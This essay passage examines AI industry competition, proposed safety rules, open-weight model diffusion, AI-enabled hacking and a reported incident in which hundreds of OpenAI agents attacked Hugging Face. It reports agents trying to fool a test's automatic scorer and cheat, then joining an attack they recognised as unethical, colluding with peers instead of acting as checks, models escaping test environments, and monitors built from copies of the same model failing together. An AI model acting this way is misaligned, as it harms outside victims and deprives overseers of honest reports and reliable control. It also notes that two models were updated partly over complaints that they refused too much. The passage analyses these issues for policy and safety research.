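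In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed specific laws. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year, or about four 90-day waits, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The full common rule delays it by 51 months, which would take 17 waits. The comparison is loose because Amodei's wait would still allow other research to continue. But it suggests that a few such waits would leave most of the danger in place if the danger is as high as Gan assumes.

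OpenAI has made a similar request. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also argue that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and say that OpenAI's own pause in training and testing hurt its competitive position. They therefore propose a series of shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before making AI more capable. The first would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said where that threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

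OpenAI, itself an AI developer, is thus describing the mechanism that pessimists fear. Its account is useful evidence, but a company that wanted a common rule for any other reason would have said the same thing.

### What the companies signed

The agreement companies have actually made is much weaker. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

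A cynical reading is that the companies want a slowdown only when nobody is offering one. They may also have lacked the power to agree on more. The government has its own reasons for wanting American companies to move fast, and all six signers are American, so a limit on the pace of development would have bound them but not developers in China.

Competition law may also discourage developers from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers several ways for them to cooperate, including sharing incident reports, testing each other's models and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. A pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, which cartels do to keep prices high, and sharing plans could reveal commercially sensitive information. The risk of an investigation may deter companies even from agreements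 that a court would eventually allow. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what kinds of cooperation on safety the law permits.

In this case, a law meant to protect competition could stop companies from escaping one of competition's dangers. The law also gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a good reason to ask the government for a rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves.

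### Do these rules protect incumbents?

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is getting the government to write rules in its favor. Fudenberg and Koh cite Ben Horowitz among the critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups that might have to follow the rules.

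The objection is stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than against others:

| Proposed rule | Likely effect on the leaders | Likely effect on smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators | A small cost compared with their sales | A heavy cost, unless the rule exempts them |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Slows them first | Gives them time to catch up |
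| Government power to block risky training | Could stop their next model | Could keep them from ever reaching the frontier |

Waiting periods do the least to protect the leaders' position, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a developer that is behind keeps racing while the leader pauses, which closes the gap between them. A slowdown could still be profitable for the leaders, who could sell their existing models for longer and spend less on new ones. Customers would be among those who lose out, because they would wait longer for better products.

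A rule can both raise profits and reduce danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, pacing does both when the hazard is high enough. So proof that Amodei's plan would make Anthropic richer would not show that the plan was unsafe or dishonest. Musk's support does not prove much either, since a developer that trails the leaders has its own reason to want them to slow down.

We would learn more if these companies supported rules that put them at a disadvantage to their rivals. For example, a leading company might accept a limit on development speed that applied only to the most capable models and exempted small developers from most of the paperwork. If it accepted only the rules that burdened small companies, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

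### What experts think of the race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 international experts compared 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025, before the events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

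Saeri and colleagues defined one of the risks, "competitive dynamics", as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts who rated it gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures, and a 7% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

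Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarize experts' beliefs and don't measure how often such things happen. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, and people may choose to study a risk because they already think it is serious. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

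The definition is also limited to competition that makes developers less safe, and the experts rated how bad the results would be. Nobody asked them whether competition also gives developers reasons to be careful, or whether the risk would be lower with one developer than with five. An optimist could accept all the ratings and still think competition does more good than harm.

The same panel also worried about the concentration of power and wealth through AI, which pessimists might accept in exchange for less competition. It estimated an 18% chance that such concentration would cause a catastrophe, falling only to 11% with practical measures. If the panel is right, the dangers of racing are easier to reduce than those of concentrated power, which is a reason to prefer rules that slow several developers over rules that leave only one.

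### What the same companies would have done alone

To measure how competition affects AI developers, we would need to know how the same companies would have behaved with fewer rivals. Researchers were able to compare New York garages that had many competitors nearby with garages that had few, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete with one another, and every frontier developer had strong rivals during these events.

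Comparing one company at different times doesn't solve this, because so much else changed. OpenAI loosened some of its rules in April 2025 and tightened its controls in August 2026, and it had strong competitors both times. In between, its models became far more capable, new laws took effect, and its agents attacked another company. Any of these could have changed its behavior, even with the same number of rivals.

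Without rivals who could overtake it, OpenAI might have tested GPT-4o for longer. But it might also have been slower to fix the model, because dissatisfied users would have had nowhere else to go. It would have had no policy from Anthropic to copy, and nobody could have judged it careless by comparing it with a more cautious company.

The public record is also lopsided. A company has much more reason to announce that it paused training than that it skipped a test because a rival was about to launch. OpenAI described the gaps in its monitoring only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Safety work that competition prevented may leave no trace, so a list of public pauses probably makes developers look more careful than they are. Unreported precautions would bias the record the other way, but companies usually like to publicize their precautions.

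Records of individual releases would be better evidence. Researchers could check whether a company tested models for less time just after a rival launched a competing product than it tested similar models at quieter times. If testing fell from the usual 20 days to 12 after a rival's launch, and the company found more faults after those releases, that would be strong evidence that competition had reduced safety. Researchers would need to exclude releases that both companies had scheduled for the same conference and compare small updates only with other small updates. Developers already have the dates and test results, and the resident evaluators in Amodei's plan could collect them from several companies.

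## Does diffusion keep power balanced and help defenders?

Having many AI systems could protect the public even if customers never choose the safer ones. Sam Altman argued in 2015 that many AIs would together restrain the occasional bad one, and supporters of open models expect those models to give the public more defenders. Whether this works depends on how far ahead one developer can get, whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and whether different AI systems would oppose one another.

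### How crowded the frontier is

In August 2025 David Sacks described five American companies with similar scores that kept overtaking one another. Epoch AI tracks this kind of contest with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous high (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On November 17 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead worth about four months of average progress disappeared in little more than a week.

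Google is also close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, about three points behind the two models that then shared first place. Google had not been so near the top since February, so a company can fall behind for months and still catch up. Differences this small are also weak evidence of which model is better. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models it shared first place with.

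Sacks's description of the scores has therefore held up for more than a year, although the leading group now looks more like three companies than five. Meta was close to that group in April, when its Muse Spark scored 155, about three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI.

Sacks has become less comfortable with the competition. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he called it "concerning" when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in July 2026. He had praised a balance among American companies, and many people who like that balance would not welcome one that includes China.

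### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later measured it with different benchmarks.

| What the researchers measured | Period | How far the best open-weight models trailed |
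|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later, because the model had not changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

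A model only a few months behind the frontier can be much less capable. The average lag of four months that Epoch AI found corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This can happen because the frontier advances in jumps, so a model that matches the leader of four months ago may be far behind if the leader has just improved sharply.

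Even so, a lag of three to seven months is short by the standards of most technologies, and AISI found the gap in hacking narrower than in 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. The short lag is a reason to worry less about a single company soon having the only capable AI, and more about dangerous models being in everyone's hands.

### Equal models, unequal computing power

Two countries can have equally good models and very unequal power, because a model does nothing without chips to run it. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If each country ran the same model on its whole share, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one.

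The number of AI agents someone can run matters because agents can divide up a task. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single test in July. A person running an equally capable downloaded model on one server does not counterbalance that many agents. Open weights spread the ability to do a task much more evenly than the ability to do it ten thousand times at once.

The figures show that benchmark scores leave out chips, one of the main sources of power in AI. But the figures compare countries, so they don't show how evenly chips are divided among the leading American companies.

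### Leads that public scores don't show

Benchmarks mostly rank models that people can buy, and a company chooses when to sell its best one. Suppose one company sells a model that scores 174 but holds back one that scores 185, while its rival sells its best model, which scores 173. The public sees a gap of one point, but the real gap is 12 points, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace.

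There is some public evidence for the much stronger unreleased models that Mills describes. An unreleased research version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Some internal models have smaller leads. In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model was noticeably better at many of the company's own tasks, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Some leads are also brief. OpenAI announced at the start of August that an internal version of Astra had made advances on ten open mathematical problems, and began selling GPT-6 Astra in September.

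A company can extend its lead by using a hidden model internally. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, both of which can help build the next model. If a company can speed up its research this way and its rivals can't, it may soon pull far ahead of them even if their scores are equal today.

Even when outsiders have tried a model, tests can fail to show its lead. In spring 2026 some people concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that they concluded this because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and because many of the benchmarks had become so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the later version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5.

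None of this proves that one company has a decisive lead, because Mills's sources describe strong hidden models at two rival companies. Those companies could be balancing each other out of public view. But the balance would include only the two of them, and people who rely on products or open weights would be further from the frontier than the published figures suggest.

### How followers catch up

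Distillation helps explain how a follower can stay within months of a leader that spends far more. The follower sends the leader's model many problems, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives it worked examples of what the leader had to discover through expensive trial and error. The follower still needs chips and skilled researchers, and copying gives it no obvious way to overtake the leader.

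Nobody can tell from public information how much of the gap distillation has closed. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open-weight releases it examined came with a full account of its training data.

Dario Amodei wants tighter controls on distillation, which he says helps China develop powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The companies that signed July's open letter in support of open weights warn against confusing distillation, which they consider a legitimate technique, with unlawful copying, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Strict controls would let leading developers pull further ahead, but unrestricted distillation lets a developer copy an ability without the safeguards that the leader built around it.

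A company can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by never selling access to it. If Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their best models for internal use, as some people around them propose, followers would have only weaker models to learn from. This could protect the public from misuse but also concentrate power. Distillation also provides much less than the complete openness that would slow the labs in Gan's model, because an AI model's answers don't reveal what its developer is working on next.

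### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain

AI that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, but attackers need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's model has a 10% chance of finding each. If defenders have fixed 90 of them, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the rest. If they have fixed 99, the chance is 10%. Defenders therefore gain most from fixing the last few flaws, which used to be the most expensive to find.

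Defenders also have advantages, because they can inspect their own code and search it for flaws before publishing it. If both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can fix much of what an attacker would have found. Who gets a new model first may then matter more than how many people eventually get it.

A flaw also stays dangerous until users install the patch, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that hospitals and public utilities often can't take their systems offline to install updates, and that many systems stay unpatched for weeks, months or years.

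AI has made this delay more dangerous. Turning a published patch into an attack used to require scarce experts, but in tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview produced working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. Digital Today reports that criminals have already exploited one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another less than ten hours after.

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch. If attackers need 21 days to work out an attack, the hospital is exposed for 9 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. The hospital could have the same AI as the attackers and still be worse off, because its delay comes from installing the patch rather than finding the flaw.

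AI might eventually help with installation too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organizations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor. In the example, a hospital that could safely install a repair within two days would be exposed for only one day. Faster installation would help the hospital more than an even better tool for finding flaws.

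### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that defenders would have a head start. It called the program Project Glasswing and offered the organizations up to $100 million in usage credits.

Epoch AI's June review found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, which are ways of using a known flaw to break in. It was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

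The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

But Glasswing also brought a lot of money, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. The volunteers who maintain curl had already used other AI tools, which seem to have left Mythos Preview little to find.

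Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage in defense may be that it raises fewer false alarms and rates the severity of flaws more accurately. This saves time for the people who check each report.

The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about diffusion. Defenders found and recorded many more flaws than usual before the public could use the model, and they had this head start only because Anthropic controlled access. But if older and smaller models can find many of the same flaws, defenders need money and staff at least as much as the newest model, and withholding the newest models from the public may hinder attackers less than it seems.

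How long defenders' head start lasted depends on how quickly open models caught up. If open models trail by six or seven months at hacking, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about October or November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in April 2026, so defenders may have had longer.

For some of them it was already too short. In October, Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in an isolated test environment, the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. It failed with Google's Chrome. Mozilla had been among the best-placed defenders in Glasswing, but finding more flaws means publishing more fixes, and attackers can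 use each fix to help find the flaw and exploit it until users have installed the update.

No wave of disasters has followed Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* points out that this is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, since the safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to change their methods, or victims may not have noticed the breaches. The lack of disasters is equally weak evidence that Glasswing succeeded. Comparing break-ins at participating organizations with those at similar organizations outside the program would provide stronger evidence.

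OpenAI has since copied the approach. In September, it initially gave only trusted testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI emphasizes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the model's weights, because people can copy the weights to private computers and remove the safeguards. AISI had little difficulty getting past the safeguards of the open models it tested.

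Publishing a model's weights makes mistakes harder to correct, because the developer can't withdraw them. Suppose a new model helps attackers more than anyone expected, causing $10 million in damage a month. If the weights are private and the developer withdraws the model after a month, the damage is $10 million. If the weights are public and defenders need two years to make the model's attacks useless, the damage is $240 million. The case against open weights is therefore strongest where defenders need a long time to respond.

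Supporters of openness reply that closed access leaves most people without the tools to protect themselves. Glasswing's partners included Amazon's cloud business and the internet company Cloudflare, but a small hospital or a volunteer programmer can't expect to be invited. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work, because a request to test a system for flaws looks much like a request to attack it. Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September partly in response to complaints that the models refused too much.

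Open models also have practical advantages for defenders. A company can run one on its own computers, so no confidential data goes to an AI developer and no supplier can change or withdraw the model in an emergency. Open models are also cheaper, though for attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimated that one of its long hacking exercises cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 got less far.

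The best example for the open side is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, a critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

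Both of them may be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face employs many people who know how to run an open model and act on what it finds. A small hospital mostly needs someone to install updates, control who can log in and keep good records. The AI Security Institute recommended these same basic measures after its tests showed that Mythos Preview could break into weakly protected systems. The tests had no active defenders, so they don't show how the model would do against a company watching for attacks.

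Publishing weights after a delay would serve both groups better than publishing them at once. If a developer first let defenders use a model to find flaws, and waited until most users had installed the fixes, attackers would gain less from the release. But that developer can't make others wait. Several open-weight developers are a few months behind the frontier, and attackers could use a similar model as soon as any of them published one.

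### Slower defenses in biology

Software is a favorable case for diffusion because people can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Western regulators first authorized a fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. Factories then had to make billions of doses. Better AI could speed up vaccine design, which was already the quickest step, but it would help less with clinical trials, manufacturing and persuading people to get vaccinated.

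Early access would also help defenders less in biology than in software. A programmer who learns of a flaw can fix it before anyone attacks, but a scientist who learns that somebody could make a new pathogen can't vaccinate the world against it in advance, and publishing the warning might help an attacker. Defenses that work against many diseases, such as clean indoor air and outbreak monitoring, don't require knowing the threat beforehand, but a country may need years to put them in place.

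These differences make irrevocable releases much more dangerous in biology than in software. Semafor notes in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) that users can remove an open model's guardrails, which restrain its biological abilities as well as its hacking. But AISI's figures cover only hacking, and the institute warns against applying them to other abilities. An open model six months behind the frontier at hacking could be much further behind or much closer at biology.

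A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model's weights don't provide. Society can therefore intervene in other ways, such as by securing DNA printers, as Jeremy Howard wants. Strong controls of this kind would make publishing a capable model less risky. But open models currently trail the frontier by a few months, so a government relying on these controls would have to put them in place within that time.

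### What happened when 1,200 agents met

Altman's 2015 argument depends on AI systems restraining one another. The attack on Hugging Face is the largest known case in which many agents had the chance to do so. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were on an unauthorized message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR and Redwood Research, describes the agents' reasoning.

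The agents mostly tried to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which led them to look for a way to cheat. Some took charge and assigned work to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Agents that noticed wrongdoing by others were therefore far more likely to assist than to act as a check.

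However, the 90% figure comes from an unrepresentative group. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the test, and most never used the board. Those that found it were usually already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to accept requests from one another.

### What copies can show about rivals

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies make poor checks on one another because they tend to fail in the same circumstances. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of misconduct. Together they would miss only 0.1% if they failed independently, but still 10% if they always failed at the same time.

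Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the attack, because copies of the same model had taken part in it. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out. A model from another company would at least not have been reviewing copies of itself.

The incident therefore shows that having many AI systems is not enough to create a balance of power. It can't show whether systems from rival developers would have behaved the same way. Two different models cooperated, which is slightly more informative than cooperation among identical copies, but OpenAI had trained both.

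Other evidence suggests that rivals' models have some of the same faults. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models that escaped from restricted test environments, according to Axios. AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests. Similar faults make it less safe to assume that one company's model will behave well when another's misbehaves, though they don't imply that the models would work together. Distillation may make this worse, because a developer that trains its model on a rival model's answers could copy that model's weaknesses along with its abilities.

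Andon Labs' simulated vending contests are more relevant evidence because the models came from competing companies. The price-fixing and undercutting in these contests suggest that models with conflicting goals may both collude with and betray one another in the same game, and neither behavior protects the public.

A better test would put agents from several developers into a copy of the July experiment, with no connection to real systems. Some groups would contain only one company's models, others would contain a mixture, and every agent would have a way to report misconduct to a person. If mixed groups reported misconduct much more often, the optimists would have good evidence that competition between developers creates a check that one developer can't provide.

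Hugging Face responded to the July attack by using GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, against OpenAI's agents. This set one developer's AI against another's, which is much of what Altman had in mind, and it was possible because Hugging Face could get a capable model from someone other than OpenAI. But people at Hugging Face had to put the model to work, and they did so after the agents had already broken in.
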